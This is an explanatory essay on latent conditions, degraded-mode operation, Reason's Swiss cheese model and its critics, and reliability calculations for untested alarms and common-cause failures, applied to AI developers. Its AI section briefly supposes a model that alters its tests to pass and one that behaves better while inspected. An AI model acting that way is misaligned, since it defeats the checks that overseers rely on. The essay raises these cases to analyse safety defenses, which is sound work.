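# Latent conditions and degraded-mode operation in safety-critical organizations, and what they imply for AI developers and regulators

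## What latent conditions and degraded modes are

Latent conditions and degraded modes are two concepts from the study of accidents in aviation, nuclear power, medicine and other fields where a mistake can kill many people. A latent condition is a weakness that comes from earlier decisions on design, staffing, maintenance or budget and does no harm until something else exposes it. An organization is in a degraded mode when it keeps operating although equipment, staff or safeguards that its designers counted on are missing or have failed. In that mode, it has fewer defenses left to stop its latent conditions from causing harm. Both concepts also apply to companies that build advanced AI, which rely on several safeguards at once and can lose some of them.

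### A house with a dead smoke alarm

A rented house has a smoke alarm in the hall and a fire door between the kitchen and the stairs. The alarm's battery died in the spring, but nobody noticed, because a working alarm is also silent when there is no fire. The fire door should close by itself, but its latch sticks, and a tenant who was tired of getting stuck behind it has wedged it open. Months later, somebody leaves a pan of oil on the stove to answer the phone. The oil catches fire, and smoke goes through the open door and up the stairs while the alarm stays silent.

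The alarm and the door are defenses. A defense is any barrier, check, person or procedure that exists to stop a hazard from causing harm, or to catch it in time. The door is meant to stop the hazard, and the alarm to catch it. Leaving the pan is an active failure, an error or rule violation with immediate effect, committed by someone in direct contact with the system. Wedging the door is also an active failure, because the door immediately stops holding back smoke. The wedge is a workaround too, an improvised way of keeping service going when the normal means is unavailable, since the tenants need to get in and out of the kitchen and the latch prevents it. The dead battery is a dormant failure, the failure of a protective system that goes unnoticed until someone tests the system or needs it.

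The latent conditions are the landlord's decisions to buy the cheapest alarms, give nobody the job of testing them and put off repairing the latch. None of these decisions started a fire, and each may have looked reasonable at the time. If the landlord also cancelled a yearly maintenance visit to save money, that could explain both the flat battery and the unrepaired latch. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one shared cause disables several defenses and removes the benefit of having more than one. The household has lived in a degraded mode since the spring but knew only about the wedged door, because the flat battery was hidden inside the alarm's case.

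Houses like this are common. For the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024), interviewers visited 1,060 households and tested 1,314 alarms. About 99% of households had a smoke alarm, yet an estimated 16% (plus or minus three points) had no working alarm of any type, and nearly all of these owned alarms. Among households that believed all their alarms worked, 16% had at least one with a fault, sometimes only a battery problem. A third of households with smoke alarms never tested them, and only 7% tested them every month, as safety advice recommends.

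Smoke alarms can fail through neglect, as when a battery goes flat, but people also disable them. According to Safety+Health's *Nearly 60 percent of home fire deaths involve missing, malfunctioning smoke alarms*, which draws on US fire data up to 2016, dead batteries caused 25% of alarm failures. In another 43%, the battery was missing or disconnected, usually because somebody had taken it out or left it out.

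Doors have a similar record. On April 21, 2026, firefighters reached a burning apartment building in the Bronx in a little over three minutes and found heavy smoke and fire on every floor. Several doors were open, including the door of the apartment where investigators believe the fire began, and two people died, according to the city's fire department (FDNY, 2026). In a 2022 Bronx fire, the flames damaged only a small part of a 19-story building, but smoke filled the stairwells and 17 people died. Two doors that should have closed by themselves had stayed fully open. Officials could not tell early on whether the doors had failed mechanically or because of something a person did, according to PBS's *Safety doors failed in Bronx apartment fire that killed 17 people*. The difference matters for inspections, because trying every door will reveal a broken closer but not that someone props a working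 door open at other times.

### Safety-critical organizations and the people in them

An organization is safety-critical when a failure in its work can kill or injure people or cause other irreversible damage. Airlines, railways, hospitals, chemical plants and nuclear power stations are the usual examples. Some hazard is inherent in the work, since a surgeon cannot remove a tumor without cutting and a nuclear reactor cannot produce power without dangerous material. These organizations cannot eliminate the hazard, so they build defenses against it. *How Complex Systems Fail* (Cook, 1998), by a physician who studied accidents, lists technical defenses such as backup systems, human ones such as training, and organizational and regulatory ones such as certification and work rules. Together these defenses normally prevent accidents, so a catastrophe requires several failures at once.

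Where many defenses overlap, losing one usually causes no accident, so people have no signal that it is gone. For example, the house with the flat battery seemed safe until the fire.

A long list of defenses doesn't guarantee much if they all depend on the same thing. Hospitals use several separate checks to avoid operating on the wrong side of a patient, but in an emergency, haste alone can defeat all of them. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Swiss Cheese Model* gives an example in which the surgeon first meets the patient in the operating room, a hurried technologist mislabels the X-ray, and nobody marks the site because the patient is unconscious.

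Researchers classify people in safety-critical work by their distance from the hazard. People at the sharp end, such as pilots, nurses and control room operators, handle it directly. People at the blunt end make decisions that set the resources and constraints of those at the sharp end. Cook and Woods (2020) place managers, system architects, designers and technology suppliers at the blunt end. In medicine, they also include government regulators, hospital administrators, nursing managers and insurance companies. A regulator is therefore both a defense and a possible source of latent conditions in the organizations it oversees.

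Air traffic control has a fairly exact definition of "degraded mode." *Guidance on Degraded Modes Safety for Operational Engineering*, from the European air traffic organization EUROCONTROL, describes degraded modes as arising from problems in the underlying system. Staff expect these modes and have procedures for them but do not regard them as normal, and the risks do not count as significant. Reduced staffing is one of the guidance's examples, so an organization can enter a degraded mode by losing people even if all its equipment works.

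Chris Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, takes a darker view in *Degraded Modes of Operations in Software Engineering*, where he defines degraded modes as times when staff struggle to maintain service and improvise solutions that break safety requirements, without assessing the risks. He says a major failure follows if nobody addresses the problem. He distinguishes degraded modes from abnormal operations, in which the strain comes from outside causes such as extreme weather or unexpectedly heavy traffic, and from true emergencies, which an individual or team error, for example, can trigger.

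The two accounts may describe different moments. A procedure for a failed display works well in the first hour but much less well in the third month, when two other things have also failed. *A Comparison of the Role of Degraded Modes of Operation* (Johnson and Shea, 2007) found that operators in rail and air traffic management develop workarounds over time, which had led to a culture of "making do". The definition of degraded mode used here covers operation with and without a procedure, because the two can look the same from the outside.

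### Where the ideas come from

Most of this vocabulary goes back to James Reason (1938–2025), an English psychologist. He began studying small everyday errors after he spooned cat food into a teapot one afternoon in the early 1970s, according to Flight Safety Australia's *This man may have saved your life*. He widened the subject after the disasters of the 1980s, including the gas leak at Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Chernobyl explosion, the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise at Zeebrugge and the fire at King's Cross underground station in London. Reason (1990) argued in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* that front-line operators are rarely the main instigators of such events and that they inherit defects from designers and managers. The ferry's crew left harbor with the bow doors open, but they were also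 overworked, undermanned and under pressure from management to keep to a strict schedule. Reason called the inherited defects latent failures. A decade later, in *Human error*, an article for doctors, Reason (2000) called them latent conditions instead. "Conditions" fits better because the decisions behind them "may be mistaken, but they need not be". He is best known for picturing defenses as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes occasionally line up.

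Reason supported his claim that trouble mostly starts away from the front line with figures from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body. The institute had analyzed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. By Reason's reading, operators initiated only about 8% of them. That figure matches the share of causes that the institute filed under failure to follow procedures (16% of the 52% that it attributed to human performance). An error by an operator who misheard a colleague or did not know what to do would be filed elsewhere, and so count against the organization. Adding all the causes under miscommunication and lack of knowledge or training brings the total to about a fifth. That is still a minority, so his conclusion holds, but how much blame falls on the front line depends a good deal on who sorts the causes and how.

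Resilience engineering came later, in the 2000s, from researchers such as Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, Cook's co-author. They were more interested in how systems keep working through events nobody planned for than in how accidents happen. They built partly on the work of social scientists who had studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control centers and nuclear plants, which had very few accidents despite running great risks. Reason was moving in the same direction. In 2001 he cited a Boeing 767 that ran out of fuel over Canada and landed without loss of life, because the first officer remembered a military runway from his air force days and the captain managed to glide there. He thought such adjustments by people helped keep a system safe, and that engineers who tried to remove the human element were making a mistake. The two schools are therefore closer than their starting points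 suggest. Resilience engineering mainly adds an interest in spare capacity to respond and in saturation, the state in which demand has used up that capacity.

### AI developers and their defenses

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the limit of what any existing model can do. Training is a long process of adjusting a vast number of numerical settings until the model's output improves. The developer does not write the model's behavior as rules, so nobody can tell how the finished model will behave simply by reading the program.

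A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and the misalignment is undetected if their checks have not revealed it. For example, a model trained to write software that passes a set of tests might learn that altering the tests works just as well. That case would be minor, but the worry is that more capable models with access to important systems could do serious harm in pursuing unintended aims.

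Five defenses help keep such a model from causing harm. During training, the developer rewards the behavior it wants and discourages the rest so that the model acquires the intended aims. Before release, staff test the model on difficult or tempting tasks and can hold it back if it does badly. Once the model is in use, people and automated checks monitor it and can restrict it or shut it off. Outside evaluators review the model or the developer's safety claims. Finally, governments can regulate developers by imposing duties, demanding information and penalizing those who fall short.

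Each of these can fail in the same ways as the house. If a software update breaks an automated monitor, the company has a dormant failure, because the screen with no alerts looks the same as it would on a good day. An executive who sets a release date that leaves testers one week instead of four has created a latent condition, perhaps for sound commercial reasons. A developer that loses a third of its testing staff and keeps releasing models at the old pace is in a degraded mode, even if no one there calls it that. These cases are hypothetical, but none of them requires unusual circumstances.

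People disagree about whether a misaligned model could do damage on the scale of a reactor accident, and therefore about how far AI developers belong among safety-critical organizations. Someone who thinks the hazard is small will not worry much about holes in the defenses. But AI could also be harder to inspect than other hazards, because a capable model, unlike a fire, might conceivably behave better while an inspector is present.

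The period after a shock matters most for the comparison. A shock is a sudden event, such as a major incident, a funding loss or a mass departure, that cuts an organization's capacity or raises the demands on it. If a fire ruins only the kitchen rather than the whole house, the family moves back in, perhaps with no alarm and a landlord who is now short of money. They may also be far more careful than before and buy three new alarms the next morning. A company or government agency could plausibly react in either way, and the AI incidents of 2026 have made it a practical matter which reaction prevails. What do safety research and the history of accidents give reason to expect if a shock short of catastrophe weakens the defenses around advanced AI, at the developers or at the bodies that oversee them?

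## Reason's model of how hidden weaknesses lead to accidents

Predicting how a shock will affect an organization's defenses requires an account of how weaknesses get into those defenses and combine. James Reason's account is the best known. He developed it over more than a decade, and the Swiss cheese picture that most people remember came last and is the least detailed. Some disagreements about the model arise because the two sides have different versions in mind.

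### How the model grew

In 1982 Reason and Klara Mycielska published *Absent Minded?*, a book on everyday lapses. Its final chapter applied the same psychology to catastrophes such as the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. Pidgeon, Lieven and colleagues (2026) write in *James Reason*, a memoir for the British Academy, that the book did not treat organizations systematically. Its psychology could help explain how a pilot came to believe he had clearance to take off, but it could not show whether the airport could handle all the aircraft diverted there that day because of a bomb threat elsewhere.

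The British sociologist Barry Turner had already studied that side of the problem. He reviewed many official inquiry reports on British accidents from 1965 to 1975 and concluded, in a 1976 paper and the book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), that large accidents have a long incubation period. During this period, anomalies pile up, people within and between the responsible organizations misunderstand each other, and the assumptions behind the safety precautions stop being true. The system is already in poor shape when somebody makes the final error, so an investigator who concentrates on that error will probably miss the more important causes.

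The American sociologist Charles Perrow drew a gloomier lesson from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems are both complex, so their parts can interact in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, so one event follows another with too little slack for anyone to step in. He thought accidents in such systems were inevitable, or "normal", and recommended that society do without some of these technologies. Turner and Reason were more hopeful because they believed the causes of accidents were mostly ordinary and built up over time, which gave people a chance to find them.

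In January 1987, after Reason gave a seminar at Exeter on everyday errors, Turner and his colleagues suggested that his account needed to include organizations. Later that year, Reason published a short article on Chernobyl that separated the operators' errors from "latent errors" in design, organization and management. He compared the latent errors to resident pathogens, microbes that live in a body and cause disease only in combination with something else, such as stress. He developed the comparison in "Resident pathogens and risk management", a paper for a World Bank workshop in October 1988. In their summary of the workshop, *Why Do Complex Organizational Systems Fail?*, Rasmussen and Batstone (1989) singled out his proposal for "pathogen audits", which would look for these weaknesses while the system was still running normally.

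The drawing came from John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer. The nuclear industry practices defense in depth, which means placing several protections one behind another so that no single failure releases radiation. In *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of the model and its critics, Reason recalls that Wreathall sketched a row of overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub in 1987, and that he himself put holes in them. The planes stood for the parts of any organization that produces something: decision makers, line management, preconditions such as trained staff and sound equipment, the productive work, and defenses. This version appeared in Reason's book *Human Error* (1990).

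Reason kept redrawing the figure as he worked with companies such as Shell. In 1993 he added an arrow from management decisions directly to the defenses. A 1995 version had two-way arrows to show feedback, but he soon dropped it. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), he reduced the main picture to hazards, defenses and losses, and put the causes of the holes in a separate triangle. In 2000 he had to explain the model to doctors, who knew less about accident research than engineers or pilots did. He drew the defenses as slices of cheese, an idea from Rob Lee, who had headed Australia's air accident investigators. This drawing left out the causes of the holes, although he still discussed them in the text.

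By 1997 Reason had also taken Wreathall's advice to call the hidden weaknesses latent conditions, since the decisions behind them need not be errors. For example, a hospital that moves its spare nurses to the emergency department will be thinly staffed somewhere else, as it would be under any other arrangement. An investigator who reads the word "failure" will tend to look for someone who failed, when there may be nobody. But the new name also made the idea less precise, because if sound decisions can leave latent conditions, nearly every decision leaves some, and an investigator who looks for one will always find it.

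### How a decision becomes an accident

In Reason's model, the path to an accident begins when senior managers divide money, equipment, staff and time between production and safety. The two goals are compatible in the long run but compete for resources in any one year. Reason (1990) gave two explanations for why production tends to take priority. First, spending on production has a fairly certain return, while the return on safety spending depends heavily on chance, at least in the short term. Second, feedback about production is quick and clear, while feedback about safety is sparse and often misleading until there is a serious accident. Managers can therefore underfund safety for years without being reckless, because the information they receive gives them little reason to stop.

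Departments then turn these decisions into working arrangements. Operations may run with too few people or a bad schedule, the training department may send out staff who don't know the hazards, and maintenance may do shoddy work. These problems create conditions in which people make mistakes, such as fatigue, haste and ignorance of the system. Poor training can produce several of these conditions, and a single condition can have several causes. Haste, for example, can come from a bad schedule, an unworkable procedure or a machine that keeps breaking down.

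People in those conditions commit active failures, which Reason also called unsafe acts. These can take almost any form, some of them bizarre, so Reason saw little point in trying to prevent each one from recurring. He preferred to remove the general weakness that produces them. For example, retraining one exhausted worker deals with a single case, but fixing the schedule may prevent hundreds of errors that nobody could have listed beforehand.

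Most unsafe acts do no harm, because some defense catches them. An accident happens when an unsafe act coincides with a local trigger and every defense has a gap at the same time. When the overworked crew of the Herald of Free Enterprise sailed with the doors open, the ship's bow was also lower in the water than usual, because of an unusually high tide and a dock that did not suit the ship. Reason argues that in such cases each factor is necessary and none is sufficient. The crew had presumably been tired on many other voyages that ended safely, so fatigue alone was not enough to sink the ship.

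The arrow that Reason added in 1993 marks a shorter route, from management decisions straight to the defenses. He drew it after reading many accident reports, including those on the space shuttle Challenger, and concluding that accidents often involve unsafe acts at the front line but can happen without them. If the fire in the rented house with the flat alarm battery had started in a worn cable inside the wall, the tenants would have done nothing wrong that day, but the landlord's decision to cancel a maintenance visit would still have left them asleep in the smoke. Reason (2000) lists untrustworthy alarms, unworkable procedures and faults in design or construction among the lasting holes that latent conditions can leave in the defenses.

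This direct route matters for organizations under strain because a company that watches only its front-line staff for mistakes could find none while its alarms, backups and inspections decay.

### Five hypotheses from 1988

Reason drew five general hypotheses from the comparison with pathogens, which Larouzee and Le Coze list:

1. The more pathogens a system contains, the more likely it is to have an accident.
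2. The more complex a system is, the more pathogens it can contain.
3. A simple system with poor defenses is more vulnerable to pathogens than a complex one with good defenses.
4. The higher people stand in an organization, the more pathogens they can create.
5. People can detect pathogens before an accident, whereas active errors are hard to predict.

All five sound like claims that someone could check, but they differ a good deal in how easy that would be.

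A researcher could test whether more pathogens mean more accidents by auditing a hundred similar plants and comparing their accident records ten years later. But pathogens are hard to count. If one understaffed maintenance team leaves twelve valves unchecked, an auditor could record one pathogen or twelve. The same audits could show whether complex systems contain more pathogens, if the auditors corrected for plant size, since a bigger plant can have more pathogens without being more complex.

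The claim about simple systems with poor defenses is nearly true by definition, because "well defended" more or less means "less vulnerable". It is interesting only when combined with the claim about complexity. Each added defense is another part that can fail in its own ways, and Reason observed that elaborate defenses make a system hard for its operators to understand. At some point an extra defense might do more harm than good, but the hypotheses don't show where that point is.

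Senior people plausibly have more opportunity to do hidden damage, since a budget affects every department, but this is hard to test. Reason used nuclear industry figures to show that operators cause few problems, but those figures don't show that executives cause most of them. Design deficiencies made up 33% of the root causes and deficient procedures or documentation about 22%, while policy problems and deficient supervision together made up less than 3%. Someone can still trace a bad procedure back to a manager who gave its writer too little time, but that is an interpretation added to the figures.

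The rest of Reason's program depends on the claim that people can find pathogens in advance. In 1990 he called the pathogen metaphor "far from being a workable theory" and compared it to the idea of the accident-prone person, which had collapsed when researchers found that the group of people with the most accidents changed rapidly. His own idea would also fail, he wrote, if investigators could identify latent failures only after a particular accident. To avoid that, someone had to find general indicators of a system's health and show that they were associated with accidents across many kinds of system.

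He also suggested possible sources for the indicators. Most organizations already collected reports of accidents and injuries, which arrive too late to prevent the events they describe. Some could audit unsafe acts, though the results rarely went beyond the lower supervisors. The most useful information would be about working conditions and the performance of whole departments, but Reason said organizations seldom collected it.

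### The critics and the replies

Larouzee and Le Coze collected the main criticisms of the model and answered them, mostly in Reason's favor. They argue that the critics attacked only the simplified version in Reason's 2000 Swiss cheese article and ignored the richer versions before it. This is fair for several critics, but it cannot be true of Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, who complained in February 2000, a month before that article appeared, that the model was too vague.

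In 2004 Erik Hollnagel, a founder of resilience engineering, classed the model as "complex linear". He meant that it goes beyond a single chain of events but still treats an accident as the sum of latent conditions and unsafe acts, to be prevented by stronger barriers. He preferred models in which causes and effects act on each other. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, added that a static picture of an organization encourages people to check each component and lose sight of the whole. Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the model does look at the whole, since it includes senior decision makers, and that Hollnagel's real disagreement is about metaphors. Reason thought in terms of pathogens, while his critics thought in terms of people who constantly adapt to their circumstances, as in the work of the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen.

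This reply succeeds only in part. The text accompanying the cheese picture does describe holes that open, close and move. The two-way arrows in Reason's 1995 drawing also represent the feedback that critics said he ignored, but he abandoned that drawing and hardly anyone has used it since, so it cannot have helped many practitioners. Apart from Reason's remarks on why production tends to take priority over protection, the model does little to explain why defenses should get worse over time instead of merely varying, so Dekker and Hollnagel were right to want more.

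Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, made a more damaging objection in 2011. She called the model a new version of the 1930s domino theory, which describes an accident as a row of falling dominoes, and wrote that "independence of the barriers is assumed", with some randomness in whether the holes line up. Independence means that the failure of one barrier does not make the failure of the next more likely, but real barriers often share a budget, a manager or a power supply, so one problem can weaken several of them. Larouzee and Le Coze reply that Leveson mistook the unsafe act for the last event in the sequence, which is the accident itself, and that the domino theory has a quite different history. Neither reply addresses the assumption of independence.

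*Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998) gives a better answer to Leveson's objection. It argues that an organization's culture is uniquely able to create gaps that line up across several defenses, and to keep them there, because culture reaches every part of the organization. Reason's 1990 account had already described one bad decision spreading into many departments, so he did not think that holes were independent. The Swiss cheese picture doesn't show this. In the 2000 article, the holes in many layers "momentarily line up", and Thomas Perneger, a Geneva health researcher sympathetic to the model, took this to mean that they open and close at random and align by chance. Leveson's objection therefore applies to the picture but not to Reason's theory. It matters most to anyone who estimates risk by counting layers of defense, because the count leaves out common-cause failure.

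Shappell and Wiegmann objected that Reason's picture gives an investigator no way of deciding what counts as a hole in a real cockpit or maintenance shed, so they developed a classification system for human error in aviation. Larouzee and Le Coze more or less concede the point but defend the vagueness. They argue that engineers, managers, regulators and doctors could all share the picture because it was so loosely defined, and they cite the poet Paul Valéry's remark that simple things are always false and the rest are unusable.

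That defense holds only as far as people understand the model in the same way. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, tested this with a questionnaire that he handed out at a health care quality conference in Amsterdam and posted online. It showed the cheese drawing without its labels and asked what the slices, holes and arrow stood for, where an active error would appear, and how to make the system safer. Of the 159 people who returned usable answers, he analyzed the 85 who said they knew the model very or quite well. Most of them worked in health policy or quality management.

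Respondents judged 15.3 of the 23 statements correctly on average, about two thirds. Perneger compares this with the 11.5 that guessing would produce, but a person who ticked nothing would have scored 12, because 12 of the statements were wrong and leaving a wrong statement unticked counted as correct. Respondents ticked fewer than half of the 11 statements that fitted the model.

| What respondents ticked | Share of the 85 |
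|---|---|
| A slice is a barrier that protects patients from harm | 72% |
| A hole is a weakness in defenses | 64% |
| A hole is a latent error | 33% |
| A hole is an unsafe act | 20% |
| The arrow is the path from hazard to patient harm | 48% |
| Plugging a hole makes the system safer | 89% |
| Adding a slice makes the system safer | 32% |

Respondents who claimed to know the model very well did no better than those who claimed to know it quite well. The sample was small and self-selected, nobody had validated the questionnaire, and Perneger himself decided which answers were right, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable. The pattern still poses a problem for Larouzee and Le Coze. Most respondents agreed that barriers have weaknesses that should be fixed, but they could have believed that without the model. Only a minority understood what was new in Reason's work, that both old decisions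 and fresh mistakes make holes in the barriers.

The last criticism came from Reason himself, who admitted in 2006 that the Swiss cheese model is "irrefutable by standard scientific methods" because no crucial experiment could lead anyone to reject it. He added that he had never meant it as a scientific model on that level. Larouzee and Le Coze agree, and they value it for helping people with different expertise talk about accidents. That is a reasonable defense of a diagram, but in 1990 Reason was more ambitious and said what would count against his idea. The hypothesis that auditors can find the important weaknesses before an accident can still be refuted.

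Larouzee and Le Coze also suspect commercial motives behind some of the criticism, because the model dominated a safety consulting market that rivals wanted to enter. They point out that Reason and Wreathall ran a consulting company too, with clients such as British Airways and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Commercial interests may well have made the debate harsher on all sides, but they don't affect whether the objections are correct.

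### Hindsight and the missing comparison

Most of the evidence behind the model consists of investigations into things that went wrong, which creates two separate problems.

One is hindsight bias, in which people who know an outcome overestimate how easy it was to foresee. After an explosion, an investigator can pull one worrying memo out of a file and see at once what it meant. The manager who received it had forty other memos that week, most of which led to nothing. Accident researchers have long warned about this bias in judging operators. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook describe how people who blame a bad outcome on erratic individuals call for their removal, more training and stricter procedures, while researchers who study the system around those individuals reach different conclusions.

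Reason's model makes this sort of judgment of operators less likely, but it can lead to the same bias against managers. Larouzee and Le Coze note that he expected almost any accident analysis to reveal latent conditions, and to reveal more of them the deeper it went. If so, finding them after an accident is weak evidence that they caused it. In 1997, Reason himself wrote that the search for distant causes might have gone too far. In 2004, a group of transport safety specialists complained that investigations could become "a desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders", even where ordinary human error was the main cause. According to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, a model's assumptions also shape how investigators carry out an analysis and, as a result, what they find.

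The other problem would remain even if investigators had perfect judgment. Suppose they find that 45 of 50 chemical plants that exploded had put off maintenance, but so had 900 of 1,000 plants that never exploded. The proportion is 90% in both groups, so the figures give no reason to think that putting off maintenance made an explosion more likely. Turner's inquiry reports and Reason's disasters were all cases of failure. The 1988 workshop also discussed failed banks, nearly 60% of which had boards that knew too little about banking or supervised too passively. Judging whether such boards make failure more likely also requires the figure for healthy banks.

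Reason knew that researchers had studied failure more than success, and he welcomed the research on aircraft carriers and other risky operations with few accidents. But studying only successes has the same flaw, because a habit common on safe carriers could be just as common on unsafe ones. Comparing successes with failures helps. In research on drivers that Reason took part in, deliberate rule violations predicted accidents better than slips and lapses did. This somewhat disappointed him, according to Pidgeon and colleagues, because he had hoped that slips and lapses would predict accidents. Accident reports alone could hardly have shown the difference, since they leave out drivers who had no accidents.

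A few studies compare organizations directly. In 1990 Reason cited one of them, a 1983 study by Urban Kjellén that matched safe and unsafe companies on other characteristics. The two groups differed most in top management's concern with safety, and next most in whether they had an effective safety information system, meaning one that collects and uses reports of trouble. This comparison is better evidence than disaster inquiries, however many there are. It can still mislead if researchers rated a company's concern for safety after learning its accident record, because a company with few accidents naturally looks concerned.

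Reason (1997) pointed out in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, a chapter of his book on organizational accidents, that airlines fly much the same aircraft with crews trained to similar standards. Yet in 1995 a passenger's risk of a fatal accident was 42 times higher on the worst carriers than on the best, at 1 in 260,000 against 1 in 11 million. He thought safety culture probably explained most of the gap. The gap is so large that something about the organizations or their surroundings must matter, but he did not measure the effect of culture separately from the effects of money or the quality of a country's airports and regulators.

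The same chapter has figures on finding trouble early. British Airways set up a reporting system in 1990 and promised not to punish staff for reporting incidents, except in rare cases of recklessness. Reports more than tripled by 1995, while the number rated severe or high-risk fell by two thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. The rise in reports alone could have meant that more was going wrong, so the fall in serious ones is encouraging. But the evidence comes from one airline with no comparison, and the measured fall depends on how consistently people graded the reports.

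### Which predictions survive

The claim that people can find latent conditions before they do harm holds up well for physical defenses. The smoke alarm survey, for example, found faulty alarms in homes by testing them. The claim holds up less well for weaknesses such as fatigue or a rushed schedule. An auditor can find these, but they are also common in organizations that never have a disaster, so finding them does little to show which organizations are in danger.

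Reason's claim that management decisions can open holes in an organization's defenses without any unsafe act also holds up. A few clear cases are enough to support it, because it is only about what can happen. Hindsight is less likely to distort the analysis when the hole is a missing inspection or a dead alarm, which anyone could have checked at the time. However, the case histories cannot show how often accidents happen this way.

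Because of Leveson's objection, the hypothesis that more pathogens mean more accidents needs amending. Ten unrelated weaknesses spread over ten defenses may be less dangerous than one weakness shared by three of them, so the number of weaknesses is a poor guide to risk. This makes the hypothesis about rank more plausible, although the nuclear figures don't establish it. Senior people may matter most because their decisions affect many defenses at once, rather than because they make more mistakes.

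Chance alignment is not adequate as a general account of accidents. If an organization loses money or staff and spreads the loss across training, maintenance and checking, it will open holes in several defenses in the same period and for the same reason. The holes will then line up much more often than they would if the slices shifted independently. This prediction covers only the effect of such shocks, not the date or form of a particular accident, which Reason thought virtually impossible to predict.

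## Why protections fail unnoticed, and fail together

The Swiss cheese model doesn't show how long a hole stays open before anyone finds it, or how often one cause opens holes in several slices at once. Reliability engineers can calculate both, at least for valves, sensors and alarms whose failures they can count. Their calculations show how an organization that checks its defenses a little less often can lose much of its protection without any visible change.

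### How long a dead alarm stays dead

If a pump on a production line stops, somebody notices within minutes, but a dormant failure, like the flat battery in the rented house, can last until the next test or emergency. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen and Rausand measure a protective system by its average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it doesn't work when needed. This equals the average share of time that the system is not working.

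Suppose that a system fails at a steady rate of λ (lambda) times a year, and that somebody tests it every τ (tau) years and immediately repairs any fault. Just after a test, the chance that the system is dead is zero. The chance then grows by roughly λ each year, so it is about λt at t years after the test and about λτ just before the next one. Because it climbs in a nearly straight line from zero to λτ, its average over the whole interval is half the final value:

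average chance of failure on demand ≈ λτ / 2

A fire alarm that fails once in ten years on average has a failure rate λ of 0.1 per year. If it is tested yearly, the chance that it is dead when a fire starts on a random day is 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 0.05, or one in 20. Testing it every three years instead raises that chance to 0.15. When a yearly test finds the alarm dead, it has been dead for about six months on average, since it could have failed at any point in the year.

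Most tests find nothing. Lundteigen and Rausand take a component that fails twice in every million hours and calculate that it will pass about 56 yearly tests before it fails one. A site with 25 such components should expect to find a failed one about every second year. Someone looking for savings who had only one component's record would see decades of test records and no faults.

The formula is an approximation. The exact chance that the system is dead after t years is 1 − e^(−λt), which is slightly less than λt when λt is small, so the exact average for the alarm with yearly tests is 0.048. The gap widens as λτ grows, and the formula is useless for an alarm that nobody ever tests, which has a 63% chance of being dead after ten years. The formula also assumes that the failure rate doesn't rise with age, that each test leaves the system as good as new, and that repairs take no time.

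A more serious problem is that tests can miss faults. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) points out that in many plants it is too optimistic to assume a test reveals every hidden failure, because the only full test would be to upset the process deliberately, which can be impractical or dangerous. Suppose the yearly test of the fire alarm reveals 90% of possible faults, and the other 10% stay hidden until somebody replaces the alarm after ten years. The detectable faults contribute 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 to the probability that the alarm is dead. The others have ten years to build up, so they contribute 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 / 2 = 0.05. The total, 0.095, is almost twice what the simple formula gives.

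Repairs can matter even more. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, two systems back each other up, each fails about once in 114 years, and a repair takes a month. If the operators keep the plant running and switch off both systems whenever they repair one, the repairs add about 57 times as much to the chance of failure on demand as the hidden failures do. The repairs add nothing if the operators stop the hazardous process while they work.

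### Two alarms and one cause

An obvious remedy is to install a second alarm. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that both are dead t years after a test is about (λt)². Averaged over the interval τ between tests, that chance is (λτ)²/3. For the two alarms with yearly tests, it is 0.01/3, or about 0.003. Multiplying each alarm's average chance of being dead, 0.05 by 0.05, would give 0.0025, which is too low because both alarms are most likely to be dead in the weeks before the yearly test.

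In practice the failures are rarely unrelated. Both alarms may have come from the same faulty batch, or the same electrician may have wired both wrongly. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, split the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic fault, such as the electrician's misunderstanding of the wiring diagram. The coupling factor is what exposes several systems to that fault, here the use of one electrician for both alarms. Other coupling factors include the same design, software, procedures, maintenance staff and location. An organization can therefore reduce common-cause failures by preventing the fault or by giving the systems less in common.

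The usual way to put a number on this is the beta-factor method, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits a system's failure rate into a share β (beta) that comes from common causes and a share 1 − β that affects the system alone. The chance that both systems are dead then has two parts:

average chance that both fail ≈ [(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

The left part is the formula for two unrelated systems, applied to their separate failures only. The right part is the formula for a single system, since one common cause disables both and they behave as one. If 10% of the alarms' failures have a common cause, the calculation for yearly tests is as follows:

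- Separate failures contribute (0.9 × 0.1)² / 3 = 0.0081 / 3 = 0.0027.
- Common causes contribute 0.1 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.005.
- The total is 0.0077, or about 0.008.

Only a tenth of the failures have a common cause, yet they account for about two thirds of the risk. Adding a third alarm of the same kind lowers the total only to about 0.0052, and no number of them can bring it below 0.005. The method exaggerates this somewhat, because it assumes that a common cause always disables every alarm, whereas a bad batch might leave one alarm out of three working. Engineers have more elaborate models that account for such partial failures.

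Staggering the test dates helps more than adding a third alarm. If the owner tests one alarm in January and the other in July, and checks both whenever one is found dead, a common-cause failure can stay hidden for at most six months. The total falls to about 0.004 with the same number of routine tests.

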